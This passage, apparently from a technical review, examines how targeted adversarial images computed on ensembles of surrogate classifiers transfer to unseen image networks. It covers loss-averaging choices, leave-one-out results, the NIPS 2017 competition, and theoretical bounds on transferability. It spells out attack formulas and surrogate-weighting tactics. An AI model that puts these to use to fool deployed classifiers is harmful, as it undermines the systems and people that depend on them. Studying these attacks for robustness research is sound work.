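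A small mathematical model in the supplement shows how two accurate classifiers can react in opposite ways to the same change. An input has 1,000 weak features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times 0.11, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Classifier A adds them up with weights 1, 2, …, 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Each answers with the sign of its total, and both are right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker then shifts the first 500 features so that they point to the wrong label. These features carry little weight in A, which is still right about 93% of the time, but most of the weight in B, which is right only about 7% of the time. With more than two labels, differences in weighting can also lead two classifiers to different wrong answers.

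### How far shared features go

How much two networks share depends on how they learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the faint patterns are useful in general. In its experiments, patterns that helped networks trained on labelled images were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Adversarial images also transferred poorly between the two kinds of network. The five networks that Liu and colleagues used all learned from the same labelled photographs, which should favour transfer, but the target label was still lost.

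The shared weakness may also lie in how networks store what they learn. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, and attacks transfer between them. The evidence for this mechanism comes from synthetic settings where the researchers could control the overlap. Under either explanation, the target label can transfer when networks have enough in common, and can be lost when the attack exploits something specific to the surrogate.

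If the target label is lost because of peculiarities of the surrogate, an attack that must also work on a second network should lose it less often. Waseda and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack with a DenseNet-121, a third design, as an additional surrogate. The ResNet-18 and the VGG-16 then gave the same wrong label to 842 images, up from 426, and different wrong labels to 216, down from 250. The number of images that failed to fool the ResNet-18 itself rose from 414 to 1,988, as would be expected if the attack could no longer rely on features that only the ResNet-18 used.

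## How is one image optimised against several networks, and does the target label then survive?

Liu and colleagues had already tried this remedy on ImageNet, computing each image on four of their five networks at once and showing it to the fifth. The fifth network gave the target label to 11–46% of the images, depending on which network they left out, compared with an average of 1.6% for images computed on a single network. Later tests with smaller changes to the image, or with networks trained to resist attacks, produced much lower rates.

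### One loss for several networks

An attack on several networks still needs a single number to minimise. Liu and colleagues average the probabilities that the surrogates give to the target label. Write p₁, p₂, …, pₖ for these probabilities, so that the subscript now stands for the network instead of the label. The attack looks for the image x′ that makes

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ) + λ · d(x, x′)

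as small as possible, where the weights α₁ to αₖ add up to 1. With only one surrogate, the first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the target label. Liu and colleagues gave each of the four surrogates a weight of ¼ and set λ to zero, as in their attacks on single networks.

In each round they computed an Adam update with a learning rate of 8 for each of the four surrogates and added the sum of the updates to the image. They ran 100 rounds, by which time the loss had stopped falling.

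This procedure differs slightly from minimising the formula directly, which would take one gradient of the combined loss and one Adam update per round. Adding up separate updates tends to even out the networks' influence on the image, because Adam divides each slope by its typical size in earlier rounds. Two networks therefore move the image by about the same amount even if one's gradient is always a thousand times smaller than the other's.

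Liu and colleagues do not specify whether each update uses the gradient of the combined loss through one network or the gradient of that network's own loss. The released code, sunblaze-ucb's *transferability-advdnn-pub*, does not resolve this, because its notes list the ensemble attacks only as a future addition. For some images, at least one of the four surrogates did not give the target label. In line with the formula, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nothing directly required each network to give it.

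### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared averaged probabilities with two alternatives, averaged logits and averaged losses. For two surrogates A and B with equal weights, the three combined losses are:

- **Averaged probabilities:** −log(½p_A + ½p_B).
- **Averaged logits:** average the two logits for each label, apply the softmax function, and take minus the logarithm of the target label's probability.
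- **Averaged losses:** ½(−log p_A) + ½(−log p_B).

Suppose there are only two labels, and A gives the target label a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.001, so the image fools A but is far from fooling B. The average probability is 0.4505, which makes the first combined loss 0.80. The separate losses are 0.105 and 6.908, which average 3.51. The target label's logit is 2.20 above the other label's on A and 6.91 below it on B. On average it is 2.35 below, which corresponds to a probability of 0.087 and a loss of 2.45.

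The next change to the image depends on the gradient of the combined loss. Let L_A = −log p_A and L_B = −log p_B be the two networks' own losses. Differentiating the loss with averaged probabilities gives

gradient = p_A / (p_A + p_B) · (gradient of L_A) + p_B / (p_A + p_B) · (gradient of L_B).

With the probabilities above, A's gradient has a weight of 0.9/0.901, or 99.9%, and B's has 0.1%, so the attack mostly follows the gradient of the network it has already fooled.

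These weights slightly overstate the imbalance, because the gradient of A's own loss is small. With two labels, the gradient of each network's own loss is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 for A and 0.999 for B. The last two columns of the table account for this by showing how the combined loss divides its weight between the two networks' logit gaps, meaning the target label's lead or deficit on each network.

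| What the attack averages | Combined loss | Weight on A (fooled) | Weight on B (not yet fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.80 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Logits | 2.45 | 50% | 50% |
| Losses | 3.51 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

When probabilities are averaged, the weight on each network's gap is proportional to p(1 − p). This weight shrinks as p approaches 1, so A and B have equal weight only once A's probability reaches 0.999. Until then, most of the change goes into making A more certain, and an attack with few steps may end before it makes much progress on B.

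The same imbalance can arise at the start of an attack, when the target label is improbable on every network. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, measured an average probability of about 9 in a million for the target labels of a standard ImageNet test set. If the target label starts with a probability of 10 in a million on one surrogate and 0.1 in a million on another, the first surrogate has 99% of the weight. A small initial difference in probability can therefore decide which network the attack works on first.

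The loss on averaged probabilities can also be low when the image fails completely on one network. If three of four surrogates give the target label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the loss is only 0.29. Averaging the four networks' losses instead would give 1.73, and this average would grow without limit as the fourth probability approached zero.

Averaged logits have a different weakness, which appears only with three or more labels. Suppose network A's logits are 4 for the target label, 6 for "pug" and 0 for "viaduct", while network B's are 4, 0 and 6. Each network assigns the target label a probability of only 0.12, so neither predicts it. But the average logits are 4, 3 and 3, which give the target label a probability of 0.58. The combined loss is therefore fairly low even though the targeted attack fails on both networks. Networks with generally larger logits also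 have more influence on the average.

### Which combination transfers best?

Dong and colleagues found that averaging the logits worked best, but they compared the three ways of combining networks only on untargeted attacks. They used Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a version of ResNet-152, leaving out one network at a time and attacking the other three. They made adversarial images from 1,000 photographs with a maximum change of 16. The next table shows how often the left-out network misclassified the images, averaged over the four networks.

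| What the attack averages | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Probabilities | 37.4% | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| Losses | 36.9% | 49.8% | 72.6% |

Logits came first in all 12 comparisons on the networks left out, and probabilities beat losses in 11 of them. The momentum column uses the method that Dong and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and updates it at every step:

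new g = μ · (old g) + gradient / (sum of the absolute values of its slopes).

The attack then moves each pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of g. Dong and colleagues set μ to 1, so earlier gradients count as much as later ones. Momentum raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points for every combination, far more than the choice between combinations did.

This ranking need not hold for targeted attacks, because the network that gets most of the weight under each method may be already fooled in one kind of attack and not yet fooled in the other. Dong and colleagues' untargeted attack tries to raise the loss for the correct label. Suppose that A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.001. The formulas and weights are the same as in the worked example, but now the image has fooled B and not A. Averaging probabilities puts 98.9% of the weight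 on A, which still needs fooling, while averaging losses puts 90.9% on B, which is already fooled. This would explain why averaging probabilities did better in these untargeted tests, and it implies that averaging losses should do better in targeted ones.

A comparison on targeted attacks is consistent with that prediction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) includes an account by a team called FatFingers, which found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities for the same number of iterations. The team justified the choice with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss on the averaged probabilities, so reducing the first also limits the second. FatFingers also tried dropping a network from a step when its loss was already low, to leave more computation for networks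 that were harder to fool.

Cai and colleagues compared all three combinations on targeted attacks and found that averaging losses worked at least as well as the other two. They used 20 surrogates, one victim (VGG-19) and 100 images. Their attack also queries the victim and adjusts the surrogates' weights after each query, so the comparison does not measure transfer alone. Still, it shows that Dong and colleagues' preference for logits is not a general rule.

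The way surrogates are combined can change the success rate by about ten percentage points. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) attacked four convolutional surrogates together and tested the resulting untargeted images on four other networks, two of them transformers. Success ranged from 72.4% to 82.3% across three ways of combining the surrogates, and reached 85.2% when they were attacked one after another instead.

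*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still averages logits as a simple and effective method, although it too describes the problem in terms of untargeted attacks. For targeted images, the evidence favours averaging losses over averaging probabilities, but it does not clearly show whether losses or logits work better.

### Testing on the network left out

Liu and colleagues ran their attack five times, each time leaving out a different network and using the other four as surrogates. This design, usually called leave-one-out, makes every network the victim once. They used the same 100 test images and target labels as in the single-network attacks.

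The table shows the victim's results and, in one column, the range across the four surrogates. The average RMSD was between 29.7 and 31.1 for targeted images and between 17.2 and 17.8 for untargeted ones.

| Network left out | Gives the target label | Has it in its top five | Surrogates that give it (range) | Accuracy on untargeted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% | 70–97% | 0% |
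| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% | 69–98% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 77–99% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% | 63–78% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% | 83–99% | 5% |

The victims gave the target label in 162 of 500 attempts, or 32%, compared with 4% for the best pair of networks in the single-network attacks. Even GoogLeNet, the hardest victim here, gave the target label to 11 images, compared with at most 1 when any other single network was the surrogate.

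Many of the remaining images came close to succeeding on the ResNets. Each ResNet victim ranked the target label among its five most probable labels for at least 86% of the images, about twice as often as it ranked the label first. On GoogLeNet, the target label was outside the top five for about two thirds of the images.

With 100 images, the exact 95% confidence interval is 5.6% to 18.8% for GoogLeNet and 28% to 48% for ResNet-152. The difference between these two networks is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but the rates for the three ResNets are too close to rank.

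When images were optimised against several networks, those surrogates gave the target label 81% of the time on average, down from 100% for images optimised against one network. Whenever VGG-16 was a surrogate, it gave the target label to at least 97% of the images, while the ResNets gave it to between 68% and 90%. Averaging the probabilities would allow this gap, as the worked example shows, but VGG-16 may simply be easier to attack. Every surrogate had the target label in its top five for at least 99% of the images.

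Success on the surrogates did not predict success on the victim. The images made without GoogLeNet had the highest average matching rate on their surrogates, at 90%, and the lowest on the victim. Three of their four surrogates were ResNets, so an image could succeed on most of the ensemble by exploiting a single architecture.

Untargeted attacks using an ensemble almost always succeeded. The victim correctly classified at most 6% of the images, although the changes were smaller than in the single-network attacks, where the RMSD was about 23. The correct label dropped out of the victim's top five for 80% to 89% of the images. Liu and colleagues say the victim's accuracy was at least 12% in all their single-network attacks, but their table includes a case of 5%, for images made on VGG-16 and shown to GoogLeNet. For GoogLeNet, the ensemble only matched the best single surrogate, though with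 less distortion.

Using several networks did not help one-step attacks in the same way. At an RMSD of about 31, the victim assigned the target label to at most 1% of the targeted images made with either version of the fast gradient method, and the surrogates assigned it no more often.

The untargeted one-step attacks on ensembles left the victim with an accuracy of 19% to 26% at an RMSD of about 17. They also failed on some of their own surrogates, which still classified up to 18% of the images correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the combined gradient is almost orthogonal to each network's gradient because the networks' gradients are almost orthogonal to one another. That does not follow when the gradients have similar lengths. The sum of four orthogonal gradients of equal length has a cosine of 1/√4, or 0.5, with each of them, so a step along the sum is half as effective on each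 network as a step of the same size along that network's own gradient. The sum would be nearly orthogonal to one network's gradient only if the sum of the other gradients were much longer than that gradient.

### What else could explain the gain?

The ensemble images were optimised against more surrogates and also had a larger RMSD than the single-network images, about 30 instead of 23. But the single-network run at a higher learning rate reached a similar RMSD, which rules out the extra distortion as the main cause of the difference in transfer.

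Extra computation is harder to rule out as the reason the ensemble attack transfers better. Each round of the ensemble attack needs four gradients, so 100 rounds take 400 gradients per image, compared with 100 for the single-network attack. Liu and colleagues did not run the single-network attack for 400 rounds. Its loss on the surrogate had stopped falling after 100, but transfer to other networks might still have improved with more rounds.

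The ensemble attack also took larger steps. Adam's first step normally changes every pixel value by the full learning rate, whatever the size of the slope, so the single-network attack starts by changing each value by 4. The ensemble attack adds four updates of 8, which can total as much as 32, or typically 16 if their signs are unrelated. Larger steps could take the image past nearby solutions that work only on the surrogates. The single-network run at a higher learning rate partly addresses this possibility too, but it matched the ensemble attack's final distortion, not necessarily its step size.

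Similarity between the networks matters more for how far the result generalises. When the victim was a ResNet, the surrogates included two other ResNets, but when it was VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, none of the surrogates was closely related to it. The matching rate averaged 42% for the ResNets and 17.5% for the other two. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim should probably expect a rate closer to 17.5%.

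Surrogates closely related to the victim cannot explain the whole gain. Images optimised against a single ResNet received their target label from another ResNet only 2.5% of the time, and the ensemble attack still succeeded on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet far more often than single surrogates had. The surrogates for a ResNet victim also covered three designs (ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet), while those for VGG-16 or GoogLeNet covered only two. The higher success rates on ResNets could therefore come from the related surrogates, the greater variety, or both.

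Later researchers changed their experiments to avoid this problem. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) uses ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, with each in turn as the victim and the other three as surrogates, so the victim's architecture is never similar to a surrogate's.

Liu and colleagues' matching rates also can't be compared directly with most later ones, because their changes to the images were larger. An RMSD of 30 is almost 12% of the brightness range and nearly twice the maximum possible under the cap of 16 used by Wang and colleagues and most others. Liu and colleagues report no targeted ensemble images within that cap, so their results do not show how many target labels would have survived with smaller changes.

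### Smaller changes and networks trained to resist

Dong and colleagues ran a similar leave-one-out test with targeted images and obtained lower rates, even though they allowed larger changes. They used seven networks, including three that other researchers had trained on adversarial images to resist such attacks. They attacked six at a time for 20 steps, averaging the logits, and capped the change at 48.

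On the four ordinary networks, the matching rate was between 3.3% and 9.0% without momentum and between 11.4% and 17.6% with it. On the three adversarially trained networks, it was below 1% in every case. One-step attacks reached the target label at most 0.5% of the time on both surrogates and victims.

They repeated the test with a limit of 48 on the RMSD instead of on each pixel value, which allows a more direct comparison with the results of Liu and colleagues. The momentum attack then reached 17.4% to 21.8% on the ordinary networks and at most 2.0% on the adversarially trained ones. Liu and colleagues had reached 38% to 46% on the ResNets with an RMSD of only about 30.

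Dong and colleagues' iterative attacks produced the target label on their surrogates more than 99% of the time, so poor optimisation on the surrogates cannot explain the difference in transfer. The two tests used different networks, images, step counts and ways of combining the surrogates. Dong and colleagues computed 120 gradients per image, compared with 400 in the other test, and up to half of their surrogates were adversarially trained. Any of these differences could have lowered transfer.

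Their results also suggest that targeted attacks can fail even when the surrogates include networks similar to the target. When they left out the ordinary Inception v3, the surrogates included two adversarially trained networks of exactly the same design and three other networks from the Inception family, but the matching rate was only 17.6% with the cap of 48. Sharing a design may help less when the networks were trained differently.

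A public competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, tested targeted attacks under tighter limits. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 images they had kept secret. Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. For each batch, the organisers set the maximum change to any pixel value at 4, 8, 12 or 16, and reduced any larger change to that limit.

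The targeted track had 65 entries. An entry's score was the fraction of cases in which a defence gave one of its images the target label. Dong and colleagues, competing as TSAIL, won with a score of 0.402. The next two scores were 0.369 and 0.368, and the organisers' best baseline, a 20-step iterative attack, scored 0.200. TSAIL also won the untargeted track, with a score of 0.782.

TSAIL had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it attacked public networks that it expected other teams to use. Its score of 0.402 therefore does not mean that 40% of the target labels transferred to unknown networks. For changes smaller than 8, TSAIL attacked an ordinary Inception v3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, giving the latter two thirds of the weight. For larger changes, it added three more adversarially trained networks but kept eight elevenths of the weight on the first two.

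This was a sensible bet, because the team that came second in the defence track had built its entry on the same public Inception-ResNet v2, adding random resizing and padding before classification. The baseline's score also supports this, since a plain iterative attack almost never makes an unrelated network predict the target label. The baseline could hardly have scored 0.200 unless many defences were close to a network that it attacked directly.

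Other leading entrants also found little targeted transfer. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, concluded that his targeted attack did not transfer well. Randomly transforming the image during the attack, which he did in the untargeted track, made targeted attacks much less successful even on the surrogates. FatFingers computed images on each of ten networks separately and tested them on many others, where the rate of matching the target label was close to zero. In the notes to TSAIL's published code, *Targeted-Adversarial-Attack*, dongyp13 cites the team's experiments and other submissions as evidence that targeted attacks hardly transfer. Every targeted entry faced at least one defence that gave none of its images the target label.

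The competition's results are compatible with the 2017 experiments, because its conditions were much harder for the attacker. No pixel value could change by more than 16, so the RMSD was at most about half that of Liu and colleagues' ensemble images, and many of the victims were designed to resist attack. TSAIL also used only 20 to 40 steps, and it attacked just two surrogates when the permitted change was smallest.

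## Why does attacking several networks help with one never seen?

Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once because they expected an image that fools several networks to be more likely to fool another. Later researchers proved theorems based on this idea by treating the surrogates as a sample from a larger population of networks. The theorems explain why more surrogates, and less closely related ones, should help, but none of them predicts the matching rates found in experiments. One widely repeated recommendation also relies on a formula for untargeted attacks, and the formula's meaning reverses when the attacker wants a particular label.

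### Overlapping regions for the target label

The direct evidence in the 2017 paper is a map of the surroundings of one targeted image. Liu and colleagues computed this image from their photograph of an anemone fish, using four networks and leaving out ResNet-101. One axis of the map runs from the photograph towards the targeted image, and the other runs in a random perpendicular direction. On each of the four surrogates, the target label filled a region of the map, and the four regions nearly coincided. ResNet-101 also had a region for the target label, which was much smaller but had almost the same centre.

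This arrangement would explain why an unseen network gives the target label to ensemble images near the common centre but not to those just inside the surrogates' regions. This explanation also fits Carlini and Wagner's result on MNIST, where a larger margin on the surrogate made the target label transfer more often.

The map covers only one photograph, and two of the four surrogates were ResNets, like the network left out. ResNet-101 gave the target label to 43% of the ensemble images, so most of the other images must have missed its region. There is also no matching map for an image computed on a single network, so it is unclear whether using several surrogates led the attack to a place where the regions overlap or the regions would overlap around any targeted image.

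### What averaging does to the gradients

A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how combining surrogates can help even when their gradients are almost orthogonal. Suppose that every network's gradient has length 1 and that any two gradients have the same cosine c. The attack takes a step along the sum of k surrogates' gradients. The dot product of this sum with an unseen network's gradient is kc, and the squared length of the sum is k + k(k − 1)c. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

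cosine with an unseen network = c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

The same steps for one of the surrogates give

cosine with a surrogate = √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

The table uses c = 0.02, a typical value among the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Number of surrogates | Cosine with an unseen network | Cosine with each surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.515 |
| 16 | 0.070 | 0.285 |
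| 64 | 0.106 | 0.188 |
| Unlimited | 0.141 | 0.141 |

Each gradient behaves like the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own. The shared part has a length of √0.02, or about 0.14. Adding gradients reinforces the shared parts, while the individual parts largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions. The cosine with an unseen network's gradient cannot exceed 0.14, because adding more surrogates gives no information about that network's individual part. The shared part may come from the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

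Attacking several surrogates at once does, however, weaken the effect on each one. With four surrogates, a step of a given size has about half the effect on each network that an equal step along that network's own gradient would have. With 64 surrogates, it has less than a fifth of that effect.

The calculation assumes that gradients have equal lengths, that every pair is equally similar, and that slopes stay constant during the step. Liu and colleagues' iterative attack roughly meets the first assumption, because adding separate Adam updates evens out the networks' influence. The second is not exactly true, since the measured cosines range from 0.01 to 0.04. The next table therefore repeats the calculation with the measured cosine for each pair and compares the results with the matching rates. The last two columns show the single surrogate whose gradient is most similar to the victim's,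 or the range of rates where several tie.

| Network left out | Calculated cosine, four surrogates | Matching rate, four surrogates | Highest cosine with one surrogate | Matching rate, that surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.049 | 38% | 0.04 | 3% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.049 | 43% | 0.04 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 46% | 0.03 | 1–3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.039 | 24% | 0.02 | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.024 | 11% | 0.02 | 1% |

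Both the calculated cosines and the matching rates are highest for the three ResNets and lowest for GoogLeNet. This is only rough support, because the published cosines are given to two decimal places and there are only five networks.

Similar gradients at the start of the attack cannot explain most of the gain. The cosine similarity between the gradients of ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 is 0.04, about the same as between the ensemble's combined gradient and VGG-16's. Yet ResNet-101 gave the target label to only 2% of the images made on ResNet-152, while VGG-16 gave it to 24% of the ensemble images. The extra distortion of the ensemble images is not the main cause either, so most of the benefit probably arises later in the attack, as the image moves away from solutions that work on only some of the surrogates.

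### Surrogates as training data

Dong and colleagues compared making an attack to training a network. Training adjusts weights to fit a set of examples, and it succeeds if the network also works on new ones. An attack adjusts pixel values to fool a set of surrogates, and the victim corresponds to a new example. Attacking a single network is like training on a single example, which usually gives a perfect fit to that example and poor predictions on others.

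In the 2017 results, an attack using four surrogates instead of one reached the target label less often on the surrogates but far more often on other networks, as one would expect if it overfitted less.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the comparison into mathematical form for untargeted attacks. They treat the training of a network as a random draw from a population of possible networks. For an altered image x, let L_P(x) be the average loss for the correct label over the whole population, and let L_E(x) be the average over the N surrogates. The attacker wants L_P to be high but can only compute L_E. If x* is the image with the highest L_P within the permitted distance of the original, the transferability error of x is

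TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x).

The error is zero for the best possible image, x*. If x is the image with the highest L_E, its error is at most twice the largest gap between L_E and L_P on any image, because x can be worse than x* only to the extent that L_E is higher than L_P for x or lower than L_P for x*.

Yao and colleagues then limit the size of this gap. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

TE(x) ≤ 4R + β · √((18γ/N) · ln(2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ)).

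Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). H measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another. It is 1 if they are independent and larger otherwise.

R is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. Each surrogate is randomly assigned +1 or −1, and R measures how closely the losses of the best-chosen image can follow these signs, averaged over all assignments. A high R means that some image can produce almost any pattern of high and low losses, so success on the surrogates is weak evidence of success on other networks. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on R that falls in proportion to 1/√N and rises with the size of the networks' weights.

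Yao and colleagues derive three recommendations from the bound: use more surrogates, make them less dependent on one another, and choose simpler ones if the attack overfits. The bound supports the direction of this advice, but it is too large to be useful for ensembles of ordinary size. The transferability error can never exceed β, yet for four independent surrogates and 95% confidence, the bound's second term alone is about 4.8 times β, even with the most favourable choice of α. That term falls below β only with 92 or more independent surrogates, and the complexity term is added to it.

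The theory also assumes that the victim comes from the same population as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues argue that this is realistic when all the networks are accurate on the same task. But attackers mostly use whatever networks others have published, and a victim's owner can choose an unusual one. For example, a network trained to resist attacks may behave so differently from ordinary surrogates that adding more ordinary surrogates helps little.

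### When disagreement between networks hurts

Yao and colleagues also split the transferability error into parts. They consider two labels, written +1 and −1, and measure the loss as the squared difference between a network's output and the correct label y. If f̄ is the average output over all networks, then

L_P(x) = (f̄ − y)² + variance of the outputs,

and therefore

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (f̄ − y)² − variance of the outputs.

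They call the squared term "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". They advise attackers to choose strong and diverse surrogates because both terms reduce the error.

The first equation is the bias-variance identity from statistics. Variance adds to the loss, which is normally a problem for a statistician but helps an untargeted attacker, who wants a high loss for the correct label.

A targeted attacker, like the statistician, wants a low average loss. For a target label t, that loss is (f̄ − t)² plus the variance across networks, so the attack does worse when their outputs for the final image differ more.

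The cross-entropy loss behaves the same way. Suppose two networks each give some label a probability of 0.5, so the average loss for that label is 0.69. If one network gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average probability is still 0.5, but the average loss rises to 1.20. This increase is progress if the attacker is trying to suppress the correct label, but a setback if the label is the target.

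This reversal comes from the shape of the loss function and does not by itself show how often an attack succeeds. With only two labels, suppressing the correct label and reaching the target label are the same thing, yet under the formula disagreement helps with the first and hurts with the second. The matching rate depends on how many networks make the target label their most probable one. Disagreement can raise that number if the networks fall short of this threshold on average, and lower it if they are past the threshold on average. Disagreement may therefore explain the few successes of a targeted attack that rarely works, even though it raises the attack's average loss.

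Surrogates can differ greatly in design and training and still agree on the label of the final image. This is ideal for a targeted attack, because a quirk of one design is then unlikely to explain the agreement. Agreement between similar networks, such as the three ResNets, is weaker evidence that the attack will work on an unseen network.

The bound of Yao and colleagues still favours less dependent surrogates in a targeted attack. It limits the gap between L_E and L_P in both directions, so it applies equally to a loss that the attacker wants to lower. For targeted attacks, the dependence term H can therefore justify the advice to use diverse surrogates, but the "diversity" term of the decomposition cannot.

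In Yao and colleagues' experiments, disagreement between the networks mattered little even for untargeted attacks. They trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The networks combined six designs, three fully connected and three convolutional, with three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. The victim was a ResNet-18. As the attack ran for up to 20 steps, the success rate and the loss both rose, but the variance stayed at about a tenth of the loss. Almost all of the increase in loss came from the networks' average output moving away from the correct label.

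In a second test, Yao and colleagues used up to 18 surrogates, and the success rate rose consistently as they added more. On CIFAR-10 the variance sometimes fell as the number grew, but it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term. The test does not separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their variety, because they added the fully connected networks first and then the convolutional ones.

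### How fast should the loss fall with more surrogates?

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), by Chuan Liu, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2017 experiments, compares two images made for targeted attacks. The first has the lowest average loss for the target label over the whole population of networks, and the second has the lowest average loss over T surrogates drawn independently from that population. As T grows, the difference between the two images shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The second image's average loss over the population exceeds the first's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so doubling the number of surrogates halves this excess.

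An invented example with a single pixel value x shows where the 1/T comes from. Let network i have the loss ½h(x − pᵢ)², which is lowest at x = pᵢ, and let the values pᵢ be scattered around a common mean with variance s². The number h is the curvature, which sets how quickly the loss rises away from pᵢ. The best x for T surrogates is the average of their pᵢ, and the expected losses are

on the surrogates: ½hs² · (1 − 1/T)

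on an unseen network: ½hs² · (1 + 1/T).

If hs² = 1, an attack on one surrogate has a loss of 0 on that surrogate but an expected loss of 1 on an unseen network. With four surrogates, the expected loss is 0.375 on the surrogates and 0.625 on an unseen network. With 64, these become 0.492 and 0.508. The expected loss on an unseen network never drops below 0.5, because the networks do not all have their minimum at the same x. Going from one surrogate to four removes three quarters of the expected loss on an unseen network that adding surrogates can remove.

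The general proof follows the same reasoning. At the best image for the population, the networks' gradients average to zero, but the average over only T networks is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√T. This shifts the minimum by a proportional distance. Since a loss rises with the square of the distance near its minimum, the excess is proportional to 1/T. Its expected size is about

(sum of the diagonal entries of A⁻¹C) / (2T),

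where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and C is the covariance matrix of the networks' gradients, both at the best image for the population.

Real attacks do not meet the conditions of this theorem. Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates and victims are not independent draws, since all are public networks trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a sign of convergence, not as an explanation of the empirical law they fitted to their success rates. When the networks are not independent, some error can remain even if the attacker adds more surrogates. In the one-pixel example, if all available surrogates came from a group whose mean pᵢ differed from the population's by b, the loss on an unseen network would include an extra ½hb², no matter how many surrogates the attacker used.

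The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at both minima, which is normally true only when they lie inside the permitted range. In the main experiments on classifiers, no pixel value could change by more than 8, and the gradient need not be zero when the best allowed value lies at that limit. Finally, the theorem describes what happens as the number of surrogates approaches infinity, while the experiments used at most 64 networks to choose 150,528 pixel values.

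A second theorem in the same paper, that C equals A for the cross-entropy loss, is harder to defend. It would make the expected excess n/(2T) for an image with n pixel values, or 1,176 with 150,528 values and 64 surrogates. For comparison, a label with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9.

Chuan Liu and colleagues state the identity C = A without proof. It resembles a standard result in statistics, but the standard result concerns a different kind of randomness. For a single parameter, differentiating −log p twice gives

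second derivative of −log p = (first derivative of −log p)² − (second derivative of p) / p.

The identity requires the last term to average to zero. In the statistical setting, the random object is an observation, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. The probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1 for every value of the parameter, so their second derivatives add up to zero. The last term therefore averages to zero if the observations come from the model.

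In an ensemble attack, the network is random and the label is fixed. Each network's probabilities add up to 1 over the labels, but the target label's probabilities need not add up to a constant over the networks, so the last term need not vanish. A population of identical networks is a simple counterexample. At the best image, every network's gradient is zero, so C is zero, but A normally is not. One surrogate is enough here, and the first theorem correctly gives an excess of zero, but the second gives n/(2T).

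Chuan Liu and colleagues also report that when they increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 30 with the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, the average gradient after ten steps shrank towards zero. They attribute this to conflicting gradients that cancel out and halt the attack, and they address it with methods that make the gradients vary less or agree more. Some shrinkage is expected, since the average of 30 gradients of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.02 has a length of only 0.23. The average gradient also becomes small near a minimum of the combined loss, so a small gradient alone does not prove that the attack is stuck.

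### Flat solutions close to every surrogate's optimum

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method. A real network's loss has many minima as a function of the pixels, so many different images can succeed on the same surrogates. Chen and colleagues ask which of these images is most likely to succeed on other networks.

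For each network i, let pᵢ be the image closest to x at which the network's loss has a minimum, and let Aᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives there. Near pᵢ,

loss of network i at x ≈ loss at pᵢ + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Aᵢ (x − pᵢ).

Chen and colleagues leave the first term alone, citing proofs that local minima in neural networks are nearly as low as the global one. Those proofs concern the loss as a function of a network's weights, so it is not clear that they apply to pixels. For the second term, without the factor ½, they show that

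average of (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Aᵢ (x − pᵢ) ≤ (average size of Aᵢ) × (average squared distance from x to pᵢ),

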